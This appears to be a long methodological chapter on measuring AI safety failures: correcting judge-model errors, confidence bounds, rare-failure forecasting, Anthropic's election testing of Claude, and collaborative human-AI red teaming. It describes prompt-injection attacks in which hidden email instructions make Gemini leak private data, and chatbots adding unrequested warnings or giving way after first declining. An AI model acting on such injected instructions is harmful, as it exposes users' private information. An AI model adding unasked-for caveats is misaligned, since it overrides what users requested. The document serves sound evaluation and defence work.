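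Reliability also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judge models better at identifying explicit violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. The study measured whether judges agreed with themselves and each other. It did not check their answers against correct labels, so judges that agreed could still have been wrong.

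A tester therefore has to check the judge on answers from the current test. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends covering several attacks, languages and styles, and repeating the check whenever the judge model changes. Comparing overall failure rates isn't enough, because a judge that misses ten harmful answers and wrongly flags ten harmless ones will still report the correct rate.

### Correcting the rate for the judge's errors

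If testers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the failure rate. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. The observed rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

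true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this correction from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who devised it to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a judge flags 6% of answers as harmful and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. The true rate is then (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.87, or about 3.4%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 34 are harmful, and the judge flags 31 of them. It also flags 29 of the 966 harmless answers, so nearly half of its 60 flags are false alarms.

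These values for the judge are realistic. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from scientific reviewers were similar. GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, and the paper applied the same correction.

False alarms distort the estimated failure rate most when failures are rare, because nearly all the answers are then harmless and the judge could wrongly flag any of them. With the error rates that Mu's figures imply for JailbreakBench, a model that fails 5% of the time would appear to fail about 15% of the time. When failures are very common, the judge reports too few of them instead.

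The correction adds uncertainty because testers estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Suppose the 6% came from 700 independent answers, and people had labelled 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers to check the judge. The 95% interval for the true rate then runs from 0% to about 7%. Labelling 1,000 harmless answers instead of 100 narrows it to between about 1% and 6%. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample first, then using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels between harmful and harmless answers.

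An overall agreement figure such as *DailySafe*'s 89.7% can't be used for this correction because it combines the two kinds of error. A judge that performs at chance can't be corrected because its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, which makes the formula divide by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable well before the sum reaches 1.

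The formula also assumes that the judge makes the same errors on the test as on the answers people labelled. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both fail exactly half the time. The judge scores 80% of each model's answers correctly, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, so the models appear to fail 46% and 60% of the time. They also cite a real case in which judges often mistook a safe way of answering peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. Anyone comparing models should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each model, and for each attack method if those differ too.

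### Why 700 variants are not 700 independent tests

Even with a perfect judge, a failure rate is uncertain because another set of prompts would give a somewhat different result. The usual formulas for this uncertainty treat every prompt as a separate piece of evidence. But variants of one seed prompt make much the same request, so a model that fails on one is more likely to fail on the others.

Statisticians measure this with the within-seed correlation, which is 0 if variants of the same seed are no more alike in their results than any other prompts, and 1 if they always give the same result. The design effect shows how much the correlation inflates the variance of the failure rate:

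design effect = 1 + (variants per seed − 1) × within-seed correlation

A set of 700 prompts generated from 20 seeds, 35 per seed, with an assumed correlation of 0.2, has a design effect of 1 + 34 × 0.2 = 7.8. Dividing 700 by 7.8 gives about 90, so the set carries about as much information as 90 independent prompts. If the model fails on 6% of the 700 prompts, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, whereas the usual formula would give less than 2.

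Writing more variants of the same seeds hardly makes the estimated failure rate more precise. In this example, doubling the set to 1,400 prompts from the 20 seeds raises the equivalent number of independent prompts from 90 to 95, while drawing 700 prompts from 40 seeds raises it to about 163. Testers therefore gain more precision by asking red teamers for new findings than by having a language model reword the old ones.

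Repeating the same prompt creates a similar problem. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) as finding that margins of error can more than triple once the analysis accounts for repeated answers to the same question.

### What zero failures can rule out

If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 300 runs, this chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so zero failures in 300 runs gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of independent runs approximates this bound. If 700 runs use variants that together provide only as much information as 90 independent prompts, the bound is about 3.3%. Testers can compare these bounds across domains when choosing where to probe next.

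If a model fails 1% of the time, someone who makes 100 independent tries has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. Chouldechova and colleagues reran 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study on Llama 2 7B Chat. That study had reported a 31% success rate with one try per prompt and no jailbreak. With 50 tries per prompt and a setting that makes answers more random, at least one try succeeded for 83% of the prompts. By comparison, many of the jailbreaks in the original study had scored below 60% on Llama 2 models. However, the two studies used different judges, and some of the prompts were not very harmful. Only one of ten prompts about political activities asked for something that clearly violated OpenAI's policy.

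*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures across a whole deployment by multiplying the failure rate by the expected number of queries. At a rate of 1%, a million queries would produce 10,000 failures. This only works if the test prompts resemble the queries, which red-team prompts rarely do. The estimate also depends on what counts as a failure, so the researchers calculate it under three definitions, ranging from harmful answers only to any answer that isn't a refusal, including gibberish.

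### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some failures are serious enough that a developer would want to know about them even if they occurred only once in a million queries. Testing for them directly would take millions of queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from a few hundred queries.

Their method uses the fact that a refusal is rarely certain. If a model would give a harmful answer to some query once in 10,000 tries, a single try will almost certainly look safe, but the query is still riskier than one with a chance of one in a billion. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and forecast how high it will get in a larger set of queries:

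1. They measure the elicitation probability *p* of every query in a small test set. In most of their experiments, they calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of one specific harmful answer, so the model doesn't have to produce the answer.
2. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), and keep the ten highest scores.
3. They fit a straight line, log(1/*n*) = *aQ*(*n*) + *b*, where *Q*(*n*) is the score that only one query in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maximums, predicts roughly this pattern for many kinds of data.
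4. They extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment and convert the score back to a probability.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on queries that a language model wrote about 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used a small set of these queries to predict the highest elicitation probability in a large set. When they went from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the settings they tried. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

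The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten riskiest. Forecasting too low is more dangerous than forecasting too high, because it can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score such estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily and still works when the estimate is exactly zero.

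Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed automated red-teaming budget on many queries from a cheap attacker model or fewer from a more expensive one. The forecasts were right about the better option 63% of the time, modestly better than the 54% from always picking the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

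These experiments used models from 2024, and the deployments they simulated were at most 1,000 times larger than the test sets. The method also assumes that people will send the same kinds of queries in deployment as in the test. An attacker who changes tactics after each refusal breaks that assumption, as does a red teamer who finds a new kind of attack.

Measuring the probability of one exact answer also misses other wordings of the same harmful information. Asking the model repeatedly would catch them, but takes many tries when failures are rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of tries by sampling answers from an unsafe model, which produces harmful ones far more often, and weighting each answer by how likely the model under test is to give it. The paper reports estimating probabilities of around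 one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Each estimate is for a single query, so testers still have to decide which queries to examine.

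## A full cycle in practice: Claude and election information

Anthropic tested Claude by hand for wrong or outdated answers about elections, then used a generated test set, made fixes, and retested. It has published numbers from several of these steps. The company's election work began in July 2023, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024).

Outside testers soon gave an idea of how common the failure was. In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects asked five models, including Claude, about election procedures. According to The Daily Beast's *Study Finds AI Models Gave False, Harmful Answers About Elections*, the testers judged just over half of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful, meaning likely to discourage people from voting. Claude gave the highest share of biased answers.

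### Policy vulnerability testing

Anthropic calls its hand testing policy vulnerability testing. Outside specialists probe a model in depth on a subject that the company's Usage Policy covers, and for elections they look for two problems. Claude may give a bad answer to a well-meant question, or it may help someone who is breaking the rules. Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) describes three stages:

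1. **Planning.** Anthropic and its partners choose the policy areas and kinds of misuse to test. These could include the mechanics of voting, equal treatment of candidates, and attempts to target voters or create disinformation.
2. **Testing.** The specialists write prompts and try each one several times. They start with questions an ordinary user might ask and move on to adversarial ones, then compare the answers with Anthropic's policies.
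3. **Review.** The two sides discuss the findings, look for gaps in the policies and safeguards, and decide which repairs should come first.

In the tests on voting, specialists asked questions such as which forms of voter ID Ohio accepts and how someone in Cape Town can register. They recorded the correct answer to each factual question and a preferred answer to each question that called for judgement. They also noted whether a safeguard had affected the response, for example by making the model refuse.

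The main failure they found was that an earlier version of Claude sometimes gave incorrect or outdated information about registration and voting requirements, without any attack. It had no internet access, and its knowledge ended at a fixed cutoff date.

Anthropic and its partners settled on about ten remedies. Four of them were to have Claude give longer answers when a sensitive question needed context, keep personal opinions out of controversial politics, state its knowledge cutoff, and refer people to authoritative sources. None of these four gives users a current fact such as the voter registration deadline. At best, they make users more likely to look it up, and retesting them can't show whether Claude's facts have become more accurate.

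Anthropic also made changes outside the model in response to the findings. It clarified its policy on election misinformation and retrained the version of Claude that checks prompts and answers for violations. It also added a banner to Claude.ai, its consumer app, that linked American users to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting guide, and European users to the European Parliament's instructions.

### Seven hundred questions about EU elections

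Anthropic then used a handful of the specialists' questions as seed prompts to generate hundreds more. One resulting set contains over 700 questions about the administration of EU elections. Reviewers read a random sample of 64 and judged 57 of them (89%) to be generally relevant extensions of the specialists' work.

With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 95%, so roughly 40 to 145 of 700 questions may be off target.

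Anthropic concedes that the irrelevant questions add noise to its results, but says the large number of questions combats it. More questions reduce only random error. Suppose Claude states its knowledge cutoff in 60% of its answers to relevant questions and in none of its answers to the others. If 11% of the questions are irrelevant, the test will give a rate of about 53%. Writing 7,000 questions in the same way would shrink the margin of error from about 4 percentage points to about 1, but the result would still be about 53% instead of 60%.

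Removing the irrelevant questions would solve this. At a minute each, one person could read all 700 in about 12 hours.

The irrelevant questions distort the results less when Anthropic compares two versions of Claude on the same set. If both versions treat those questions alike, a real gain of 40 percentage points would appear as about 36. The comparison could also overstate the gain, because a system prompt that mentions the cutoff date may lead Claude to bring it up unnecessarily. Anthropic says it counted mentions of the date where they were appropriate, but doesn't explain who or what judged whether they were.

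A relevant question can also have a wrong reference answer. Anthropic sent questions back to the specialists when checking them required expert knowledge, but it published no error rate for the reference answers. It released some of its election evaluations, so outsiders can inspect those questions.

### Two repairs and their retests

Anthropic used the EU questions to test two of the remedies. For the first, it added Claude's knowledge cutoff, August 2023, to the system prompt. It also instructed Claude to answer as a well-informed person from that month would, and allowed it to tell the user so when relevant. Anthropic then compared Claude 2, a research version of Claude 3 Opus without the system prompt, and the public Claude 3 Opus with it. It reports a 47.2% improvement in how often the model cited its cutoff date.

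For the second, Anthropic rewarded the model during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) for referring people to authoritative sources. Anthropic reports that Claude 3 Opus, which had this training, showed a 10.4% improvement over Claude 2, which did not, in how often it made these referrals when appropriate.

Anthropic's wording leaves open whether these are percentage points or relative changes, and the difference is large. If Claude had originally cited its cutoff date in 40% of answers, a relative improvement of 47.2% would raise that to 59%, while a gain of 47.2 percentage points would raise it to 87%. The 10.4% improvement would raise it to 44% if relative, or 50% if measured in percentage points.

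The second comparison can't isolate the effect of the fine-tuning. Claude 3 Opus was a new generation of model that differed from Claude 2 in many ways besides the reward, so it might have referred people to official sources more often even without that reward. A fair test would have compared two versions of Claude 3 Opus, one trained with the reward and one without.

The first comparison is better designed because it includes Claude 3 Opus with and without the system prompt. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 47.2% is the difference between those two or the difference from Claude 2. In the first case, most of it probably comes from the prompt, though the prompt also contained other instructions. In the second, it also includes the effect of changing models.

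France called a snap election in the summer of 2024. Claude's training data ended that April, so it did not include the new dates, and no test set written before the announcement could have contained the right answer. The retest published in June had already shown an improvement, but this problem required further work. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) describes how the company responded by stating the cutoff date more clearly in both the system prompt and the election banner.

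By the end of that year Anthropic had run more than a dozen rounds of policy vulnerability testing, with regular tests before elections in India, South Africa, Mexico, Britain, France and the European Union. During the US election period it tested Claude's responses to misinformation narratives every day. It also took about 100 enforcement actions over elections worldwide, ranging from warnings to bans.

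### The tests of April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published before that year's US midterm elections, gives scores for two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| What the test measures | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate response to 600 election prompts | 100% | 99.8% |
| Appropriate response in simulated influence operations | 94% | 90% |
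| Use of web search for questions about the midterms | 92% | 95% |
| Even-handedness on political topics | 95% | 96% |

The 600 prompts are 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. If Anthropic ran each prompt once, Sonnet 4.6 made one mistake. Zero failures on the 300 harmful prompts would put Opus 4.7's failure rate below about 1%, provided the prompts are independent and resemble what people ask. Anthropic says it based the prompts on how people talk to Claude about elections.

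These scores can't be compared with results from 2024 because the policy has changed. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) prohibited using Claude for campaigning or to promote a candidate, party or issue. By April 2026, the company counted requests for campaign content as legitimate. Claude should probably have refused to write a candidate's leaflet in 2024, but it should write one now.

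An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to manipulate public opinion, for example with fake personas. Anthropic tests for this by simulating conversations in which the user works through the tactics step by step. One model responded badly in 6% of these conversations and the other in 10%, far more often than on the 600 prompts. Anthropic doesn't give the number of conversations, so the 4-point gap between the models could be due to chance. It also says the released models run with extra monitoring and a system prompt, which should lower the risk.

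Before launching Opus 4.7 and another model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic also tested for the first time whether models could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting. With training and safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to test the models' capabilities, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks. Anthropic judged that both would still need substantial human direction in a real campaign. It doesn't say whether the near-perfect scores on the 600 prompts affected its decision to add this test.

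The web-search test covers the failure that the specialists first found. Claude can now look up recent information, so Anthropic wrote over 200 questions about the midterms, each in three wordings, and counted how often the models searched. The test doesn't establish Anthropic's conclusion that users who ask about the midterms consistently get up-to-date information, because a model can search, find last year's page, report the wrong deadline and still pass. The April update contains no score for whether Claude's answers about voting were correct, although accuracy was the first item on Anthropic's 2024 list of behaviours to evaluate.

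### Later models and outside reviews

Repeating the tests on later models revealed a regression. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published that September, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor, Opus 5, in multi-turn conversations about influence operations. Its election-integrity results were also slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. On the autonomous-campaign test, a variant with reduced safety training was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

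Political even-handedness moved the other way. This test checks whether Claude treats opposing views with equal care, so a model that defends one position at length and gives the other a single sentence scores poorly. Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 and two smaller 5.5 models scored 99%.

Anthropic had also asked three outside organisations to review how Claude handles political topics, and they found problems that such a score can miss. The Future of Free Speech and the Collective Intelligence Project found that Claude rarely refused but sometimes added unrequested warnings or counterarguments. It might, for example, insert the opposing view into an email supporting a cause. A model that did this equally to both sides could still look even-handed. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the older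 Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to soften arguments for right-leaning positions.

Anthropic asked the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and the McCain Institute to help test for misuse. Researchers from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue had also worked on Anthropic's early election tests. Financial Express reports that the two institutes tested Claude's safeguards in the United States, Israel and Brazil, but the article gives no results.

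### The midterms

Three weeks before the vote, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported on a sample of 250,000 conversations from one week in September. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002%, or roughly five conversations, contained requests that broke the election policy. That count could easily have been two or twelve by chance, and it includes only the violations that Anthropic's analysis recognised. Even so, people asked about elections a few hundred times as often as they broke the rules, and what matters for most of them is whether Claude gets the facts right.

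The best evidence on that comes from outside the company. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presents interim results from Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit Gardner founded. Its researchers put common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, to seven chatbots and AI search tools. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races for Congress and governor.

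In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, skip a required step or turn up on the wrong day. Claude did worst of the platforms for which Gardner gives a separate figure. One in three of its answers to voting questions was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. The tools gave a refusal, an error or no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

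NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes one of the errors. When asked how to vote in a Michigan congressional district, Claude gave online and mail registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. A voter who relied on Claude's dates could have missed the chance to register by either method.

Anthropic objected that the researchers had run some of their tests through its programming interface, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. This is a reasonable concern, since the election banner, for example, appears only in Anthropic's own app. But the banner doesn't correct the wrong deadline in the answer. The researchers also told NPR that they had compared the interface with the website and got similar results, though the comparison was internal and the article gives no figures from it.

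Timing may explain some of the errors. Anthropic planned to start answering voting questions with official state information in late October, according to Financial Express, so answers collected earlier that month would not have benefited. This remedy differs from the four Anthropic named in 2024 because it supplies the missing fact instead of warning the user that it may be missing. Gardner's summary doesn't give the size of the October sample or explain how the researchers graded the answers, so the "one in three" figure is hard to check. Even if the true rate were somewhat lower, Claude's answers about voting would still look unreliable.

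NPR also probed five chatbots by hand, posing as New York voters with different politics. All five at first declined to recommend candidates, and Claude said it wouldn't tell the user whom to vote for. When the reporters added that they were in a hurry and asked for a quick list that matched their views, every chatbot except Google's Gemini supplied one. A test that stopped after the first answer would have recorded a proper refusal. Claude's second answer was not clearly a failure, since the reporters had stated their views and asked which candidates shared them. Anthropic would have to decide whether it was one before turning the exchange into a test.

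After the vote, Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) concluded that its safeguards had pointed people to reliable sources and that misuse had remained rare. Neither conclusion covers the accuracy of Claude's answers. On Election Day, more than 5% of American conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in September. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide when the question was about a judicial race or ballot measure. NPR's reporters had asked about state offices and the legislature, and Gardner's researchers had asked about Congress and governors, so neither group had tested Claude on judicial races or ballot measures.

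## Using automated results to decide what people should probe next

Anthropic's counts of Election Day conversations gave it a reason to test Claude's answers about judicial races and ballot measures by hand in the next round, since the counts can't show whether Claude answered well.

Scores from automated evaluations can guide testers in the same way. Five kinds of result are worth having a person investigate, because software can detect the pattern in them but can't explain it.

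| Automated result | Question for the tester |
|---|---|
| Many failures resemble each other | What do these prompts share, and does the model still fail on new prompts that share only that? |
| A score changes suddenly between model versions | Did the model change, or did the prompts, the judge or the policy? |
| Judges disagree about the same answers | Is one judge wrong, or does the written rule not cover this case? |
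| The model becomes more capable in an adjacent subject | What could someone now do with its help that the previous version couldn't help with? |
| A domain has few tests | What would users or attackers ask here that no existing prompt resembles? |

### Groups of similar failures

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, showed how to reduce a large number of failures to a few questions that a person can investigate. They used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind, to write half a million opening questions for a chatbot based on the same model. A classifier judged 18,444 of the chatbot's answers (3.7%) offensive.

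Software then sorted the failed questions into 100 clusters by the meaning of their words. One cluster contained questions about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible or faced no consequences, and another covered its mistakes and embarrassing moments. In the first cluster, the chatbot went along with a dubious premise. The researchers suggested giving it examples, in its training data or instructions, of a speaker rejecting the premise or declining to answer. A tester could check whether dubious premises explain the failures by writing questions with such premises about unrelated subjects.

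A search for common phrases in the offensive answers also turned up a joke about dyslexic people that appeared 546 times in the training data. A developer can remove a joke like that before training the next model.

The largest cluster of failures isn't necessarily the most important. When Perez and colleagues rewarded the question-writing model for drawing out offensive answers, its success rate rose above 40%, but it had learned to repeat one trick, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". The researchers recommend examining small groups of failures as well, because a failure that is rare in generated questions may be more common in real use.

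Stored answers can also reveal failures that the test wasn't designed to find. Perez and colleagues needed a new scoring rule, but no new prompts, to search the answers to the same half million questions for text copied from the training data. They found 1,709 answers that reproduced at least 13 consecutive words.

Human testers and software each found material that the other missed. Of the 100 phrases most associated with offensiveness in the chatbot's answers, 37 were absent from an earlier dataset in which paid testers had attacked chatbots by hand. The human testers relied more on provocation, as 36% of their opening questions were offensive, compared with 2.3% of the half million from Gopher. A classifier judged what was offensive, so the figures include its errors, and the chatbot was much weaker than current ones.

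### Changes between model versions

A worse safety score on a new model can have an innocent explanation. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that model family, Gemini 2.5 Flash had 6.4% more policy violations than Gemini 1.5 Flash on an automated test of answers about images. Google had trained the newer models to refuse fewer harmless requests and expected this to affect the safety scores.

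People therefore reviewed the answers that the automated tests had flagged. Most were false alarms or not serious. The losses were concentrated in explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, usually for creative work such as historical fiction. The next tester can now ask a much narrower question than why the score got worse, such as how far the model should go in writing a bigoted character for a novel. Google doesn't report how many answers were reviewed, so readers can't judge how likely the reviewers were to miss a rare serious one.

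An improved average can also conceal a new weakness. Google tested whether instructions hidden in an email could make Gemini send a user's private information to an attacker. It used three automated methods to write the instructions and reported the success rate of the best result from each:

| Attack method | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly rewrites a persuasive message | 96.2% | 68.0% | 40.8% |
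| Adds random text and keeps what helps | 84.4% | 67.2% | 4.2% |
| Builds scenarios such as role-play | 82.2% | 98.4% | 53.6% |

Between the first two models, the average of the three rates fell from about 88% to 78%, but attacks using role-play scenarios became more successful. Google attributes this to the model's greater capability, which gives attackers more to exploit. Someone who saw only the average would have had no reason to ask testers to probe role-play. Google trained the 2.5 models to resist hidden instructions, and all three rates then fell below those for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

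### Gains in an adjacent subject

A model can become more dangerous in a domain without failing more often there. For example, a model that gets much better at programming may refuse requests for malicious code as often as before, but the code it does provide is more likely to work. A test that only counts refusals would miss this, so the programming score is a better guide to whether people should probe the model for malicious code.

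Google's Frontier Safety Framework formalizes this signal. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without mitigations, and sets lower alert thresholds as early warnings. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach a critical level, but it crossed the alert threshold for helping people carry out serious cyberattacks. Google responded by planning more frequent cyber tests and speeding up its work on mitigations.

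On the older cyber tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74 of 76 easy challenges and one of 13 hard ones. Google concluded that the first set was too easy and the second too hard to show much difference between model generations. A newer test of separate skills, such as gathering information about a target and avoiding detection, showed a clear gain, and the model solved six of the 12 challenges meant for experienced professionals. A tester should check whether a test could have detected a change before treating an unchanged score as evidence of unchanged capability.

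### Disagreement between judges

When two judge models disagree about an answer, a person has to read it. Sometimes one judge has made a mistake, and testers can add the answer to the labelled examples they use to check judges. In other cases the scoring rule is unclear. Two judges could disagree about the absurd news story about pirates that Wan and colleagues described if one scored compliance and the other scored plausible harm. Testing more prompts of the same kind wouldn't settle that disagreement, because the team has to decide what to measure.

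Testers should also read a random sample of the answers the judges agree on, because a search for disagreements would miss the shared mistakes that *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes.

### Dividing the testers' time: an illustration

Suppose a model fails on eight of 400 independent prompts in domain A and none of 40 in domain B. A team that ranked domains by observed failure rate would send everyone to A, where the rate is 2%, compared with 0% in B.

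But 40 prompts are too few to rule out a high failure rate. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 3.9% for A and 8.8% for B. (Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives 7.5% for B because this shortcut puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.) If failures in the two domains are equally severe, the testers should start with B, since its failure rate could plausibly be more than twice the highest plausible rate for A.

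Weighting the upper bounds by severity can reverse their order. The next table shows each upper bound multiplied by a severity weight, where a failure with weight 3 is three times as bad as one with weight 1.

| Severity in A | Severity in B | Weighted bound for A | Weighted bound for B | Probe first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.9 | 8.8 | B |
| 2 | 1 | 7.8 | 8.8 | B |
| 3 | 1 | 11.7 | 8.8 | A |
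| 1 | 3 | 3.9 | 26.4 | B |

Domain A comes first once its failures are more than about 2.3 times as severe as those in B. People have to choose the severity weights and may reasonably disagree, but the team only has to agree on whether the ratio is above or below 2.3.

The testers wouldn't need to spend long on B. If they tried another 60 prompts there without a failure, B's upper bound would drop to about 3.6%, slightly below A's. Software can run 60 prompts in minutes, so the testers' work would be thinking of 60 requests that differ from the first 40 and from each other. Meanwhile, somebody should read the eight failures in A to see whether they have a common cause.

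One weakness of the method is that a domain with no tests has an upper bound of 100%, so it would rank first however far-fetched the harm. The team therefore has to decide which harms are plausible before it calculates the bounds.

The ranking also depends on how the team divides its domains. If it split A into ten topics of 40 prompts each, at least two topics would have none of the eight failures, and so would have the same 8.8% bound as B. Comparisons are fairer when the domains are about equally broad.

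Testers can't always follow the ranking. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teaming for generative AI, found that testers often negotiate their plans with developers and clients, particularly when an outside firm does the testing, and that the organisation's priorities limit what they cover. A ranking still gives them a reason to ask for time in a neglected domain.

### People and models searching together

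In several experiments, people and a language model searched for failures together, each using what the other had just found. The earlier experiments tested simpler systems than today's chatbots, but they provide the clearest evidence that a system can score well on automated tests and still have many undiscovered failures.

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, introduced a tool called AdaTest. The user starts with a few test sentences on one topic. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 writes many similar ones, and the software runs them on the model under test and lists the most likely failures first. The user keeps the valid tests, sorts them into topics and asks for more. Each round builds on the tests the user kept, so the search moves towards valid tests that the model is likely to fail.

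Ten people with a background in machine learning tried AdaTest and CheckList, the template method described earlier. They tested a commercial service that labels text as positive, negative or neutral, and GPT-2, which they used to complete sentences. They had eight minutes for each task and started from four tests that the model passed. With AdaTest they found about five times as many failures per minute as with CheckList.

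CheckList had already tested the same commercial service on two of these topics and measured error rates of 4% on clearly positive sentences and 0% on negated ones. The AdaTest users still found many failures in both. For example, the service correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive but called "I really like this place" neutral, an error that a fixed template in the past tense would not have revealed.

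Ribeiro and Lundberg also recruited 24 people without technical training, half progressive and half conservative. The participants looked for acceptable political statements that Perspective, a service for moderating online comments, would wrongly label as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with an interface that showed Perspective's score while they typed. Everyone used AdaTest second on each topic, though, so practice may explain part of the gain. Other people checked the statements and accepted those written from the participant's own political perspective about twice as often as those written from the opposing one. Testers working in an unfamiliar domain may therefore report more failures that turn out not to be real.

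AdaTest suggested tests based on their similarity to earlier ones, so users had little control over the direction of testing. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues extended it into AdaTest++ in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023). Users could ask for particular kinds of test in ordinary language, see their topics in a tree with passes and failures, and mark an answer "Not sure".

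Six employees of a technology company each used AdaTest++ for half an hour. Three looked for bias in a commercial sentiment service and found an average of 27.6 failures each. The other three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot based on GPT-3 and found an average of 19.6 each. Together they covered 26 topics. The bot invented restaurants in Seattle and failed at simple arithmetic, and the sentiment service rated being born into a poor family as negative. Nobody did the same tasks with the older tool, so we can't tell from this study how much the new features helped.

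The language model wrote most of the tests that exposed failures, but people often supplied the starting point. One participant began with arithmetic questions because a child's maths textbook was nearby. Participants also used "Not sure" for questions such as whether an iPhone is better than an Android phone, where nobody had told them what a good answer would be. These "Not sure" responses showed gaps in the instructions rather than faults in the bot.

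Khani and Ribeiro (2023), in *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, then tested whether AdaTest had missed any failures. The earlier researchers had used AdaTest to repair six kinds of error in a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing, and had continued until failures became hard to find. Khani and Ribeiro started from the same examples with their own tool, CoDev, and quickly found about five more categories of failure for each supposedly repaired error.

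CoDev uses disagreement between two models to choose what the user should label next. It trains a small model only on the user's examples of one idea, for example that mentioning someone's religion is neither positive nor negative. A language model then writes sentences on which the small model and the main model are likely to disagree, and the user labels them. CoDev uses each label to correct whichever model was wrong. It also tests some sentences on which the two models agree, since both could be wrong.

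Four people tried CoDev in a pilot study. At first they corrected clear mistakes, but the suggestions gradually moved to cases where the users couldn't decide on the right answer. At that point, a red team would need a policy decision more than another round of testing.

Khani and Ribeiro also found that repairs can cause new failures on related inputs. They trained a model on AdaTest's examples for one kind of error and then added its examples for a related kind. Among 50 sentences that the model labeled differently after the second step, 24 had gone from right to wrong. With CoDev's examples, the figure was seven of 50. A repair is therefore a reason to probe related behavior, even if the model passes every regression test for the original failure.

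*PersonaTeaming* (2026) applies similar ideas to generative AI. In its study, 11 industry practitioners rewrote test prompts in three sessions, first without the tool, then with suggestions based on fixed categories, and finally with suggestions based on personas, which are imagined users that participants could create and revise. Personas could help a team consider users unlike its own members, but they are no substitute for people who belong to the communities being imagined.

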